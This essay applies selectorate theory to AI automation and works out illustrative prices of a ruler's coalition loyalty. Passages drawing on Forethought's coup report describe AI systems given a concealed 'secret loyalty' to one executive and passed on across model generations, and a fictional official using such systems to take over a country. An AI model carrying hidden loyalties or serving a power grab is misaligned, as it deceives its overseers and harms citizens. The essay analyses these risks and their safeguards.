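# Selectorate theory and the price of loyalty when AI leaves a ruler needing only a few thousand people

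## The theory and the question it is asked to answer

Selectorate theory is a formal political science model of how rulers stay in power. In the model, every ruler, elected or not, depends on a group of supporters, and the size of that group determines how the government spends its money. A ruler who depends on a few hundred people can pay each of them well. Millions of supporters are too many to pay well individually, so a ruler who depends on them can keep their support more cheaply by providing things that everyone enjoys, such as courts, schools and clean water.

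The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow built selectorate theory. The word "selectorate" is older than their work, and *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a critical assessment of the theory, goes back to the word's original use in writing on authoritarian systems. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) outlined the theory without equations, and *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) added the mathematics. *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita, Smith, Siverson and Morrow, 2003) asked why leaders who bring peace and prosperity lose office while others who preside over corruption and war stay in power. *The Dictator's Handbook* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2011) retold the argument for general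 readers as a set of rules for keeping power.

In their 2002 article, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues put the average autocrat's time in office at about twice the average democratic leader's. They argue that the policies that serve the country also keep the ruler in power only when the ruler needs the support of many people. How well the data support this explanation is disputed, and Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, object to the statistics in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' book.

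### The ruler, the rival and the people they compete for

The ruler controls public spending and wants to keep that control. A rival wants the job and bids for the ruler's supporters. The selectorate is everyone who could become one of the supporters a ruler needs, and S is their number. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler must keep to stay in power, and W is the smallest number of supporters that is enough. Everyone else in the country is an outsider, including the rest of the selectorate.

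*Institutions, Incentives, and Power*, a set of university lecture slides on the model, has a standard example for each kind of regime. The last column here follows from the definition of an outsider.

| Regime | Selectorate | Winning coalition | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Adult citizens | A majority or plurality of voters | Voters on the losing side, non-voters, children |
| One-party state | Party members | The central committee | Ordinary party members and everyone outside the party |
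| Junta | Military officers | The generals and colonels who matter most | Other officers, soldiers, civilians |

The selectorate and the winning coalition are harder to identify in real cases. The slides count party members as the selectorate of a one-party state, but in their 2001 essay Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues counted nearly the whole Soviet electorate, because almost any citizen had some tiny chance of rising to prominence. Even for a democracy, they were unsure how to count the winning coalition. Bill Clinton's in 1992 was either the 43 percent who voted for him or only as many of them as he needed to beat George Bush's 38 percent. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* goes further and questions whether the two concepts are of much use in autocracies without effective formal rules of succession. That objection will matter for AI scenarios, since few of them specify such a rule.

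The numbers can differ enormously between countries. In a 2011 talk about their book, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith put W at about 35 million votes for an American president. For North Korea under Kim Jong-il, Smith said there was an argument over whether it was seven or eight.

### Private rewards, public goods and a thousand dollars

In each period the ruler has revenue R to spend on private rewards and public goods. The ruler can give private rewards, such as money, shares, government posts, monopolies and protection from the law, to chosen people and withhold them from others. Public goods, such as national defence, public health, the rule of law and clean air, reach everyone and cost p per unit. Coalition members get both kinds of benefit, while outsiders get only the public goods.

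Most policies mix public and private goods. Defence protects the whole country and also enriches contractors, who gain more or less depending on whether the government opens contracts to public bids or hands them to cronies. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues take another example from the political scientist Robert Bates, who described African governments that bought all crops at a low fixed price and then offered cheap loans, seed and fertiliser, which they could steer to favoured farmers. Because most policies are mixed, the model's central claim is that the public share of spending grows with W.

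The 2002 article gives an example of why. A ruler has $1,000. She can spend it all on a public good worth $20 to everyone in society, or divide it among her coalition as private rewards. If she has 10 supporters, each would get $100 and prefer the money, but if she has 100, each would get only $10 and prefer the public good.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues stop at those two cases, but the point where supporters' preference flips is easy to work out. With W supporters, private payments are worth $1,000/W to each and the public good is worth $20, so the two are equal when W is 50. At 40 supporters, each person's share is $25 and they prefer the money. At 60, it is less than $17 and they prefer the public good.

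This calculation does not include the country's population. Suppose 10,000 people live there. The public good would then be worth $200,000 in total, two hundred times what it costs, but a ruler with 10 supporters would still pay out the cash, and the other 9,990 people would get nothing. She would do this even without malice, because if she bought the public good instead, a rival could offer her supporters five times as much.

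There is also nothing special about 50. The switch comes at the budget divided by the worth of the public good to one person, so whether a coalition counts as small depends on how much money there is to divide. To take invented figures again, $10 billion split among 5,000 supporters is $2 million each, and not many public goods are worth that much to any one person. By this reckoning a few thousand people can be a very small coalition. (The full model is smoother than the example. Supporters there want some of each kind of benefit, and the ruler shifts the mix gradually as W grows.)

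### What the model assumes

Rulers want to survive in office, and whatever else they may want, they need the office to get it. The ruler spends an amount m of the revenue R on the coalition and keeps the rest for her own purposes, so she looks for the smallest m that will keep the coalition loyal.

The theory assumes that supporters are identical: they have the same tastes, receive equal private rewards, and count equally toward a coalition. This is plainly false of most real coalitions. *Building blocks of politics*, a long overview of the theory that Bueno de Mesquita read before publication, concedes in the discussion below it that a campaign donor matters vastly more than a single voter. The assumption would probably also be false of a group of AI specialists, where one person may understand a system that the others do not.

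The ruler falls only if fewer than W of her own supporters stay with her and at least W members of the selectorate back the rival. Because she keeps exactly W supporters, the rival has to win over just one of them, together with W − 1 people from outside the coalition, who have little to lose by joining him. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conjecture that if the rival didn't need W backers of his own, the ruler would keep more than W supporters in case a few defected.

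The rival needs only one defector and can offer his entire budget, but the ruler survives because the rival cannot make a believable promise about later years. Once in office, the rival will choose his lasting coalition from the whole selectorate, so a defector's chance of a place in it is only W/S. In a hypothetical coalition of 5,000 drawn from a selectorate of 5 million, that is one chance in a thousand. The resulting reluctance to defect is called the loyalty norm. It is stronger when W/S is small, which makes supporters cheaper for the present ruler to keep. Patient supporters are also cheaper to keep. Their patience is measured by the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that shows how much they value a reward next period relative to the same reward today. An equation combines these effects into a price.

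### A few thousand people, and two meanings of "needed"

Suppose AI systems did most of the work of government, industry and the army, and the remaining work depended on a few thousand people, such as the engineers who maintain the systems, the staff who run the data centres and the officers who command automated forces. Could a ruler buy their loyalty cheaply, and what would the rest of the population receive?

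A quick answer to the question depends on treating two meanings of "need" as if they were the same. On this answer, because the group is small, the same spending on private rewards gives each member more, and the ruler has no reason to spend much on anyone else. *On selectorate theory and the narrowing window*, a short forum post, draws roughly this conclusion in a single step: AI reduces the number of people a winning coalition needs, and political systems then favour a smaller group at the expense of the others.

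A ruler can need people in two ways. The ruler may need a person's support to stay in office, because that person's defection could put a rival in power. Or the ruler may need a person's work, because production or force the ruler depends on would stop without it. If Smith's count was right, Kim Jong-il needed the support of seven or eight people to stay in office. He also needed the work of great numbers of North Korean soldiers, farmers and miners, who had no say in who ruled. An American president may need the vote of a retired woman in a swing state, though nobody needs her labour. A ruler usually needs both the support and the work of a general who commands troops.

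Selectorate theory is about how rulers keep office. In the 2002 model, a member of the selectorate decides only whether to back the ruler or the rival. Nobody can go on strike, and the revenue R arrives in every period whatever people do. *Building blocks of politics* similarly describes all of the model's residents as working and paying taxes, whether or not they are in the coalition.

Labour does enter the wider theory, in an extension of the model where Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let citizens choose how hard to work once the ruler has set a tax rate. This choice limits how much the ruler can take from workers, but it does not mean she has to buy their loyalty. One of the rules in the 2011 talk is to tax people heavily, but not so heavily that they stop working, unless foreign aid can make up the difference. The exception for aid points to what political scientists call free resources,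 or worker-free revenue: income that does not depend on the population's labour, such as oil rents or, in the AI case, the output of automated industry.

Most writing about AI and power concerns the second kind of need. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) observe that even dictators today rely on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, and argue that advanced AI could remove that reliance. The forum post *Extreme power concentration* puts the automation of labour first among the causes of such concentration. Another post, *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, warns that strikes lose their force when production hardly needs workers, and that fewer people can constrain a government by refusing to cooperate when its police and soldiers are automated. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing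 AI output, predicts that governments will respond less to citizens once they no longer depend on citizens' work.

These arguments may well be right, but they don't directly show that W falls. A country could automate every job and its ruler would still need millions of votes, as long as elections were honest and the loser left office. For W to fall, somebody must also stop counting the votes or stop obeying the result, and whether automation makes that easier is a separate question.

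In a dictatorship the two meanings are closer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator's supporters as the people who administer the state and prevent uprisings, and considers what happens when loyal machines can do both jobs. The people who can put down a revolt could often install another ruler too, so replacing them with machines would plausibly shrink the coalition itself. *The Logic of Political Survival* allows for this by defining a coalition as a group large enough that its support gives the leadership political power over everyone else, whether that power rests on votes or on guns.

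The same distinction applies to the few thousand specialists. If they could transfer control of the automated systems to a rival, they belong to the winning coalition, and the model can be used to work out what the ruler must pay them, provided others in the selectorate could replace them. If they can only stop work, the model does not include that action. A specialist whose refusal would halt something the ruler needs, and who cannot be replaced in time, is an indispensable worker. Such workers have little reason to fear being one of 5 million candidates for 5,000 places, which is the fear that lets the ruler buy loyalty cheaply in the model.

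## How AI could shrink the group a ruler needs

A ruler would depend on just a few thousand specialists only after AI had taken over what millions of other people now do for her. Those people produce goods, pay taxes, staff government offices, and serve in the army and police. AI could replace people in all of these roles, but how much that would shrink the winning coalition depends on the role, and in some cases the coalition might not shrink at all.

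Most writing on the subject has no formal model. In its report on AI-enabled coups, Forethought starts from what advanced AI could do and asks who would lose the power to refuse an order. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams*, reviews theories of why democracy arose and asks which of the causes would survive automation. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, comes closest to a formal theory, though he uses no equations. In his account, people accept elections as long as they expect to gain more from them than from backing a dictatorship, after subtracting the cost of keeping others from voting. The forum posts that apply selectorate theory to AI by name argue by analogy, and they leave out the size of the selectorate (S), which matters as much to the price of loyalty as the size of the winning coalition (W).

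### Production and tax revenue

Governments today depend largely on the work of their populations. One theory in von Knebel's review connects this dependence to the vote. It holds that in the late nineteenth century, owners of capital in Britain and the United States came to rely on educated workers, which gave those in power a reason to accept universal schooling and gave workers bargaining power. Von Knebel also points out a weakness in the theory. The gains from schooling take decades to appear and are spread across the whole economy, so a single factory owner had little reason to pay for it.

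AI systems would replace the office workers, and robots would replace the manual workers. Forethought cites a rough estimate by Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. For office work, Forethought calculates that if AI systems in 2030 needed no more computing power than a human brain, AI companies could afford to run 1 to 10 billion copies. Each copy could work about five times a person's hours, so together they would equal 5 to 50 billion workers. This result depends heavily on the assumption about efficiency, and it measures how much labour the computers could supply, not how many jobs they would take.

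Whom a ruler would still need depends on how far automation goes. Boix distinguishes two outcomes. In quasi-automation, AI replaces everyone except very highly skilled workers. In full automation, no stage of production employs anyone, and the owners of capital receive all the income. In 2021 he thought quasi-automation was more likely. A country that runs on a few thousand key workers would still be quasi-automated, but close to full automation.

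Boix expects highly skilled workers to be replaced last, based on a 2017 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne. They rated transport, office and factory jobs as the easiest to computerise, and jobs that produce new ideas as much harder. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, by contrast, a company automates AI research first, then other mental work, then physical work, so the researchers who build the models would lose their jobs before electricians do.

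The two orders leave a ruler dependent on very different people. If Boix is right, the last people needed are scientists and engineers, who are few and hard to replace. If Forethought's scenario is closer to the truth, they are the people who repair chip-making machines, build data centres and keep power stations running. There are probably many more of them, and a ruler could train replacements for most, though perhaps not for the engineers who understand a particular chip-making machine.

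Von Knebel reports that human talent is still a bottleneck in AI development, and that Chinese firms have recruited chip engineers from Taiwan and South Korea. The sources for the bottleneck date from 2020 and 2023, which is old for a claim about AI research. Von Knebel adds that AI has begun to automate chip design. Even a lasting shortage of talent would not protect most people, because a country can compete for a few brilliant engineers without educating everybody else.

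In the model, all of this mainly affects the revenue, R. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the total mental work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as that done by humans, and predicts very rapid industrial growth once AI catches up. If that happens, the ruler will have far more to tax.

It is less clear whether the ruler can collect the tax. Boix expects AI to make wealth more mobile, because digital know-how can be used anywhere and governments struggle to control it across borders. Von Knebel leans towards seeing AI capital as tied to a place, like oil, though the review treats the comparison as unsettled. Both could be right about different assets, since a company can move its software abroad quickly but can't move a data centre or the power station beside it. A ruler with data centres in her own territory could therefore raise a lot of tax from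 AI, while one whose country buys its AI services from abroad might lose income tax and gain little in return. Forethought worries about the ruler who can collect the tax, because a government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens prosper.

None of this changes W by itself, because keeping a power station running does not give an engineer a say in who rules.

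### Administration

A ruler needs officials to collect taxes, enforce laws, run courts and count votes. They have some freedom in how they carry out an order, and they can refuse one they think illegal or tell the press about it. Forethought argues that a head of state who replaced them with loyal AI systems would remove this check. She would also be able to use powers she now holds only on paper. Governments often can't enforce all their laws because they lack the staff, and with cheap AI labour a ruler could enforce them fully against her opponents and leave her friends alone.

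In a democracy, W could fall sharply if AI systems that obeyed the head of state took over the electoral commission's work. She would then need only the people who could change or expose those systems, instead of millions of voters. Forethought mentions electoral commissions among the bodies that exist to restrain the executive. Automating the tax office or the benefits office would replace far more workers but reduce W much less.

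The last people a ruler could do without in administration would be those who decide what instructions the AI systems follow and those with the access and skill to check. They may include people whom nobody thinks of as technical. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president puts AI systems throughout the executive branch and tells them to prioritize his directives and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but it makes no difference. The president still needs the courts to let him go ahead, and he pressures them until they do, so some judges remain essential after thousands of civil servants have become dispensable.

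AI would also help a ruler watch people. Boix explains that a dictator never knows how much of his support is sincere, and that better information would let him stop plots before they start. His example is China, which had 176 million surveillance cameras by 2017 and had begun trials of software that picks out particular voices in phone calls. Von Knebel similarly argues that the Soviet leadership could not process all the information a centrally run economy needs, and that AI might turn this weakness into a strength.

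Surveillance of this kind doesn't necessarily reduce the number of supporters a ruler needs. A dictator who depends on 500 generals and ministers still depends on them when he can read their messages. He may find it easier to catch defectors, but the 2002 model doesn't include the risk of getting caught.

### Armed force

The need for armies may once have been a ruler's best reason to share power. Von Knebel describes how states needed very large armies to win wars, and leaders could raise them more easily by giving political rights to the men they called up. Wars also cost money, and citizens who paid higher taxes asked for the vote in return. On this account, many of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars because rulers needed soldiers. In selectorate terms, this need led rulers to accept a larger selectorate and winning coalition.

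An automated army would remove the need for soldiers as a reason to extend the vote, but it would not take the vote away from people who already have it. Von Knebel's history explains why the winning coalition (W) grew, and the conditions that would shrink it again may be different.

The more direct effect is on coups. Forethought counts more than 200 successful ones between 1950 and 2010 and observes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough, provided that other forces did not intervene. The plotters therefore also needed a much larger number of soldiers to stay in their barracks. They could not count on this in established democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Machines that obey one person would replace both the soldiers who have to join a coup and those who might stop it. Boix expects that a government may at some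 point have a fully robotic police force too.

Von Knebel doubts that drones will soon replace the whole defence workforce, but this view rests on two studies from 2010 and 2014, and drone warfare has changed a great deal since then. The last people needed would probably be the commanders whose orders the machines accept, the specialists who protect the machines from hackers, and the crews who repair and rearm them. Only the commanders and some of the security specialists could hand the force over to a rival, since the most a repair crew could do is stop it from working after a while.

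The number of commanders depends on how the army organizes control of its machines. Forethought recommends that armies keep the existing chain of command, with junior officers each in charge of a small group of weapons, or require several people to approve any action by a large group of weapons. It also suggests that courts could veto unlawful orders. In a hypothetical force of 1 million machines, a limit of 200 machines per officer would require 5,000 officers, but raising the limit to 10,000 would reduce that to 100, even with the same technology. A ruler who wanted to depend on fewer people would try to raise the limit, and the officers would have good reason to resist.

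### What this does to W, S and R

AI could shrink the winning coalition (W) where it replaces people who can decide who rules: soldiers, police, and the officials who make an election result binding. The effect would be most direct in a dictatorship, where those people already make up most of the coalition. Automating ordinary production would probably raise government revenue (R) without changing W.

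The effect on the selectorate (S) is harder to predict, because it depends on who could replace a supporter. Forethought expects companies and governments to restrict access to the most capable AI systems as these become more dangerous. It also expects automated AI research to leave perhaps only senior leaders with access. People learn to run such systems by working with them, so restricted access would leave few outsiders able to replace a supporter, and S would shrink. A single national AI project would have the same effect, since there would be no competing companies whose staff could serve as replacements.

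S could also grow. If AI systems guided people through the job, a competent officer or manager might learn to supervise an automated power grid in weeks, and thousands of people who could not do the work today would become possible replacements. Whether S grows or shrinks probably depends more on security rules than on how difficult the work is.

The table uses invented numbers to show why the change in S matters. It starts from a dictatorship with 50,000 essential supporters (W), then shows three cases in which W falls to 5,000 but S differs. The third column gives a defector's chance of a lasting place in the rival's coalition. The last column gives each supporter's share of $10 billion divided equally.

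| Case | W and S | Defector's chance (W/S) | Equal share of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 50,000 of 5 million | 1 in 100 | $200,000 |
| Only W shrinks | 5,000 of 5 million | 1 in 1,000 | $2 million |
| W and S shrink in proportion | 5,000 of 500,000 | 1 in 100 | $2 million |
| Only trained specialists qualify | 5,000 of 10,000 | 1 in 2 | $2 million |

If supporters care only about private rewards and value each extra dollar equally, a coalition of 5,000 costs the ruler as much in total as one of 50,000. The ruler has a tenth as many people to pay, but so does the rival, who can now offer each of them ten times as much. To keep them, the ruler has to pay each of them ten times as much too.

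A smaller coalition saves the ruler money when W falls and S does not, because the loyalty norm then becomes stronger. When W and S shrink in proportion, a defector's prospects are the same as before automation, so the loyalty norm gives the ruler no new advantage. In the last row, the ruler is worse off than before automation. Someone with an even chance of a permanent place under the rival risks much less by changing sides, so the ruler must pay more to keep that person.

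The forum posts' conclusion therefore holds only in some versions of the AI scenario. It fits a ruler who can pick the 5,000 loyal officers she needs from a population of millions. It fits much less well if only 10,000 people alive can run the systems she depends on and she needs 5,000 of them, even though W, the size of the winning coalition, is the same in both cases.

AI might also let a rival take power without persuading any member of the ruler's coalition. Forethought describes what it calls secret loyalty, in which a chief executive trains AI systems to obey him while they appear to serve the government, and each generation of systems passes the hidden loyalty on to the next. If the army later adopted such systems, he could use them to take power. Selectorate theory does not account for this, because the ruler could pay all her supporters generously and still lose.

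### Testing "a few thousand"

The figure of a few thousand people is an assumption. Forethought, von Knebel and Boix discuss which kinds of people a ruler would still need, but don't estimate how many. *The benevolence of the butcher*, a forum essay, uses a number of roughly that size, but it too is hypothetical: "say, 10,000 people" own all the automated capital. These owners might not know how to run a data centre, and they wouldn't include a worker who could shut one down but owned no shares.

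In some scenarios, a ruler needs far fewer than a few thousand people. Forethought describes a fictional official, Nathan Reeves, who heads a national AI project in 2030. He gradually replaces its human researchers with AI systems that obey only him, until he gives orders directly to machines instead of working with dozens of teams. He has the systems build a hidden loyalty to him into the army's weapons, and he eventually takes over the country. On this path, a ruler would need a few thousand people only for a time, as the group shrank from the millions needed today to one man with his machines.

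There are also good reasons to think the number would stay far above a few thousand. Boix reports that in 2020 Apple employed 147,000 people, Google 135,000, Microsoft 163,000 and Facebook 58,000. Together that is 503,000 people, so a group of 5,000 would be about 1 percent of the workforce of these four firms.

These figures are several years old and can't settle the question. Most of those employees had nothing to do with AI, and a company hires people who add to its profits, even if it could keep running without them. On the other hand, the total leaves out chipmakers, the firms that build chipmaking machines, and electricity grid operators. A better count would estimate how many people at each of these organisations could walk out before the systems failed, and how long the failure would take. A data centre might run for months without the people who designed its chips, but perhaps only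 for hours without power.

A few thousand people can staff only a limited number of posts around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post staffed day and night takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and illness. A group of 5,000 could fill about 1,190 such posts. If the country had 200 critical sites, counting data centres, power stations, chip factories and military command posts, each would have about six people on duty at a time. That might be enough for a highly automated site on a normal day, but it would leave few people to handle a large repair or an attack.

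Some of the people a ruler needs may also live abroad. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across several democratic countries, so that no single country controls them all. A ruler who needed chips would then rely on foreign engineers. She could buy their products or try to recruit them, as the Chinese firms did, but they have no say in whether she stays in office, so they belong to neither her winning coalition nor her selectorate. Counting them would make the group whose work she needs much larger but leave W unchanged.

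Safety rules could also keep up the number of people a ruler needs. Forethought recommends that separate human teams control different stages of AI development, even after machines could do all of it, and that several people review the code. These rules would preserve jobs that the technology had made unnecessary, because the people in them could notice an attempt to take power and refuse to help. A ruler who tried to abolish the rules would need the cooperation of at least some of the people whose jobs depended on them, unless she could force the change through without it.

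The strongest reason to expect a large W is that many of the countries leading in AI hold elections. Boix thinks a complete breakdown of democracy in a rich country is unlikely. Of the 69 democratic breakdowns he counts between 1800 and 2007, half happened in countries with an income per person below $2,500, a third in countries between $2,500 and $5,000, and none in countries above $10,000. He also expects elections to correct some of the damage AI does, because politicians who fear losing office will pay for education or block the technology when voters lose their jobs. As long as that works, W in a large, rich democracy stays in the tens of millions.

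That record is reassuring, but it comes from economies that needed their workers. Boix himself expects AI companies that employ only a small part of the population to resist paying for broad public programmes, and he warns that their owners could use money to drown out other voters. In the United States, the richest 0.01 percent of households gave 10 to 15 percent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40 percent in 2012. Von Knebel cites a finding that economic development helps prevent democratic decline but gives no protection once the decline has begun. In a rich democracy, W might therefore stay in the millions for a long time and then fall quickly, after automation has made most citizens unnecessary for production and defence.

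## What sets the price of replaceable supporters

A ruler who depends on 3,000 supporters has to pay each of them enough that they turn down a rival. That amount depends mainly on what the rival can offer, which in the 2002 model is all of the state's revenue for one period. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues express the result as an equation for supporters whom other members of the selectorate could replace. With a few added assumptions, the equation gives a sum of money.

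### The ruler's offer and the rival's bid

The model is a game that repeats without end. In each period, the ruler first names her coalition and announces what she will spend on public goods and how much each supporter will get in private rewards. The rival sees her offer, names his own coalition and makes a counter-offer. All members of the selectorate then choose between the two at the same time, and the winner delivers what he or she promised. A ruler who survives faces a new rival in the next period.

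Supporters also have feelings about the candidates, such as friendship or a shared ideology, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call affinity. Everybody knows how much each member of the selectorate likes the present ruler, but nobody finds out who likes the rival until he is in office. The ruler fills her coalition with the W people who like her best, because they are the hardest to tempt away. The rival aims his bid at the coalition members who are least attached to her.

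The challenger's best bid is to spend all of R on his backers in his first period. This can still be worthwhile for him because holding office is valuable in itself. In later periods he spends only m, as the previous ruler did, on a coalition of whoever turns out to like him best. The defector who put him in power may not be among them. The defector can't firmly commit to him either, because the defector may come to dislike him.

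A defector can therefore expect one very large payment, followed by a W/S chance of a place in the new coalition. A loyal supporter gets a smaller payment now but is sure of the same amount in every later period. The ruler has to make these two prospects equally good for the least attached member of her coalition, and she keeps whatever money is left. Her whole coalition then stays loyal, and the rival ends up one backer short even though everyone outside it prefers him. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call this outcome the holding equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of plans in which no player can do better by changing only their own.

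### The condition that keeps a supporter loyal

Let v(m, W) stand for a coalition member's welfare in a period when the ruler spends m on a coalition of W people, in the mix of private rewards and public goods that suits them best. Let u(m, W) stand for an outsider's welfare from the public goods in that same spending. With personal affinity at zero, the price of loyalty is the m that solves this equation, a rearranged form of the one that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues published:

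v(m, W) = (1 − δ) · v(R, W) + δ · [(W/S) · v(m, W) + (1 − W/S) · u(m, W)]

The equation comes from comparing what a supporter gets by staying loyal with what they get by defecting. A loyal supporter receives v(m, W) in every period. The next period's reward counts for δ of today's, the one after that for δ², and so on, so the whole stream is worth v(m, W)/(1 − δ) today. A defector receives v(R, W) once. In each later period, the defector has a W/S chance of receiving v(m, W) and otherwise gets u(m, W), so the later periods are worth δ/(1 − δ) times the expected reward in each. Setting the two totals equal and multiplying both by 1 − δ gives the equation.

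The term with v(R, W) is the rival's one-off payment, converted into an equal payment in every period. The term with u(m, W) is the value of the public goods a defector would still enjoy after being dropped by the rival. If life is pleasant even outside the coalition, a supporter has less to fear from losing a place in it.

Affinity changes the price a little. If even the least attached supporter likes the ruler somewhat, that person will stay for less money. If supporters' feelings were strong enough, the ruler could keep her coalition without paying it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues rule this out by assuming that affinities are small, so that money decides the contest.

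### What raises and lowers the price

In the holding equilibrium, m rises with W and R and falls with S and δ. The effect of revenue, R, matters most for an AI transition. A rival can offer more when the state is richer, so the ruler has to spend more to match him. If automation multiplied her revenue by ten, she could not keep paying her supporters the old amount and pocket the difference.

S and W matter mostly through their effect on the loyalty norm. A supporter dropped from a larger coalition also loses less, because a ruler with many supporters gives more of their reward as public goods, which the dropped supporter keeps.

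Patient supporters get less in this model. The ruler can guarantee future payments and her rival can't, so the more weight supporters give the future, the less she has to pay to keep them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues write that "patience is not a virtue", whereas many theories of cooperation treat it as helpful because patient people give up quick gains to keep a good arrangement going.

Rulers and their supporters therefore want different institutions. A ruler does best with a small coalition drawn from a huge selectorate, which in practice means a dictatorship with universal suffrage and rigged elections. Almost anyone could then join the coalition, but each person's chance would be tiny. Her supporters would prefer a small selectorate. If those supporters are AI specialists, they and the ruler could disagree over training and security clearances. The ruler would want to train and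 clear many more people than she needs, and the specialists already in post would want to keep the numbers down.

Time in office matters too, though it isn't in the equation. In the model, a new ruler learns at once who likes him. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues acknowledge that this actually takes years, and that until then his supporters can't be sure he will keep them. His coalition is therefore less stable at first. This fits their observation that autocrats who survive the first few years often stay in power until old age or illness removes them.

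### Three thousand supporters and a trillion dollars

To get a price in dollars, it is necessary to assume how much supporters value money. The simplest assumption is that they receive only private rewards and value them in proportion to the amount, so that twice the money is twice as good. An outsider then gets nothing, and the equation reduces to

m/R = (1 − δ)/(1 − δW/S)

The sums below are illustrations calculated from this formula, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues did not publish them. Suppose the state takes in $1 trillion a year, each period lasts a year, δ is 0.9, and the ruler needs 3,000 supporters.

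If the ruler can choose her supporters from a selectorate of 300,000, she must spend about $101 billion a year on them, or $34 million each. If the selectorate has only 6,000 members, she must spend about $182 billion a year, or $61 million each.

These sums are so large because the ruler has to match a rival's offer. The rival can divide $1 trillion among 3,000 people, a one-time payment of $333 million each. With a selectorate of 300,000, a loyal supporter's $34 million a year is worth about $336 million today. A defector would get the $333 million and a 1 in 100 chance of later payments, which adds only $3 million, so staying loyal and defecting are worth the same. With a selectorate of 6,000, the chance of later payments is 1 in 2 and adds about $273 million, so the ruler has to offer a stream of payments worth $606 million today.

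Most of the savings from a larger selectorate come from the first few thousand people added. Raising S from 6,000 to 12,000 would lower the ruler's cost from $182 billion to $129 billion a year. That saves about $53 billion, or nearly $9 million a year for each of the 6,000 extra people, which would pay for a lot of training. Raising S from 12,000 to 300,000 would save only another $28 billion a year.

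The case with 6,000 people is close to the limit of the holding equilibrium, which requires W to be no more than about half of S. If the ruler needed a larger share, she could survive by denying the rival a coalition instead. Suppose the selectorate had 4,000 members and W were still 3,000. She would need to keep only 1,001 members, because the remaining 2,999 would leave the rival one short of a coalition. The matching equation for this case gives a cost of about $43 billion a year. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think such systems are rare.

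The assumption that twice the money is twice as good is probably wrong for people this rich. If supporters value money by its square root, four times the money is only twice as good. The ratio in the formula then has to be squared, and the price falls to about $10 billion a year ($3.4 million per supporter) with a selectorate of 300,000, and $33 billion a year ($11 million per supporter) with one of 6,000. A rival's $333 million is about a hundred times as much as $3.4 million, but these supporters would value it only about ten times as much.

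It isn't clear which assumption fits better. Square-root values seem more realistic for an engineer who wants a comfortable life. But a general who has to share the money with his officers, or a minister who hopes to buy companies and newspapers with it, may find almost as much use for the last million as for the first.

Either way, the total hardly depends on the number of supporters once that number is small. The table shows this as W falls and the selectorate stays at 300,000. Its annual figures are illustrative and come from the same formula.

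| Supporters needed (W) | Total if value is proportional | Per supporter | Total if value is square-root | Per supporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | $182 billion | $1.2 million | $33 billion | $220,000 |
| 30,000 | $110 billion | $3.7 million | $12 billion | $400,000 |
| 3,000 | $101 billion | $34 million | $10 billion | $3.4 million |
| 300 | $100 billion | $334 million | $10 billion | $33 million |
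| 30 | $100 billion | $3.3 billion | $10 billion | $333 million |

From the top row to the bottom, the coalition shrinks to a five-thousandth of its size, while the total falls by less than half in one case and about 70 percent in the other. Almost all of that drop happens before W falls to 3,000. Below 3,000, the total stays near a floor of 10 percent of revenue if supporters value money proportionally, and 1 percent if they value it by its square root. The floor exists because a rival with fewer people to win over can offer each of them more.

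If the value of money is proportional to its amount, a ruler who needs 3,000 supporters instead of 30,000 saves about $9 billion out of $110 billion. Having few supporters therefore does not by itself make them cheap to buy. Whether $101 billion is cheap is partly a matter of taste, since it leaves her almost $900 billion for other purposes.

### How long the rival's generosity lasts

The rival can offer his whole budget for only one period, so the price depends heavily on how long a period lasts. A period ends when the new ruler can drop the people who helped him to power and pay his own favourites instead. The equation does not fix the length of a period at a year.

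Suppose he could do this after a month. With proportional values and a selectorate of 300,000, the ruler would have to pay only about $9 billion a year, or $3 million per supporter, because the rival could tempt them with just one month's revenue. If he needed four years to replace them, she would have to pay about $346 billion a year. (These are illustrations too. They use the same yearly discounting as before, so δ is 0.991 for a month and 0.656 for four years.)

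AI surveillance could lower the price of loyalty. A new ruler who could read everyone's messages might learn within weeks whom to trust. The people who helped him take power would know he could then replace them, so they would expect little reward for defecting, and the current ruler could pay them less. Complicated automated systems might raise the price. If a new ruler needed years to train replacements, the people running the systems when he took over could expect to keep their posts for that long.

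A simpler version of the model, in *Institutions, Incentives, and Power*, has no floor. The contest happens only once, and a victorious rival picks his coalition at random from the selectorate before he pays anybody, so even the person whose defection put him in office has only a W/S chance of any private reward. If the politicians offer only private rewards, the ruler has to spend just W/S times R. That is $10 billion for 3,000 supporters out of 300,000, and $100 million for 30 supporters. The total falls to zero along with W, as in the quick argument. When replacements are scarce, however, this version gives a higher price than the 2002 model. With 3,000 supporters out of 6,000, the ruler would have to spend half her revenue, or $500 billion.

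The crucial difference is whether a rival can pay defectors for defecting itself. If he can put money in their foreign accounts beforehand, or hand out ministries on the day he takes power, the 2002 model is the better guide and a small coalition is still expensive. If they must rely on his promises for their entire reward, a small coalition can be very cheap, provided replacements are plentiful.

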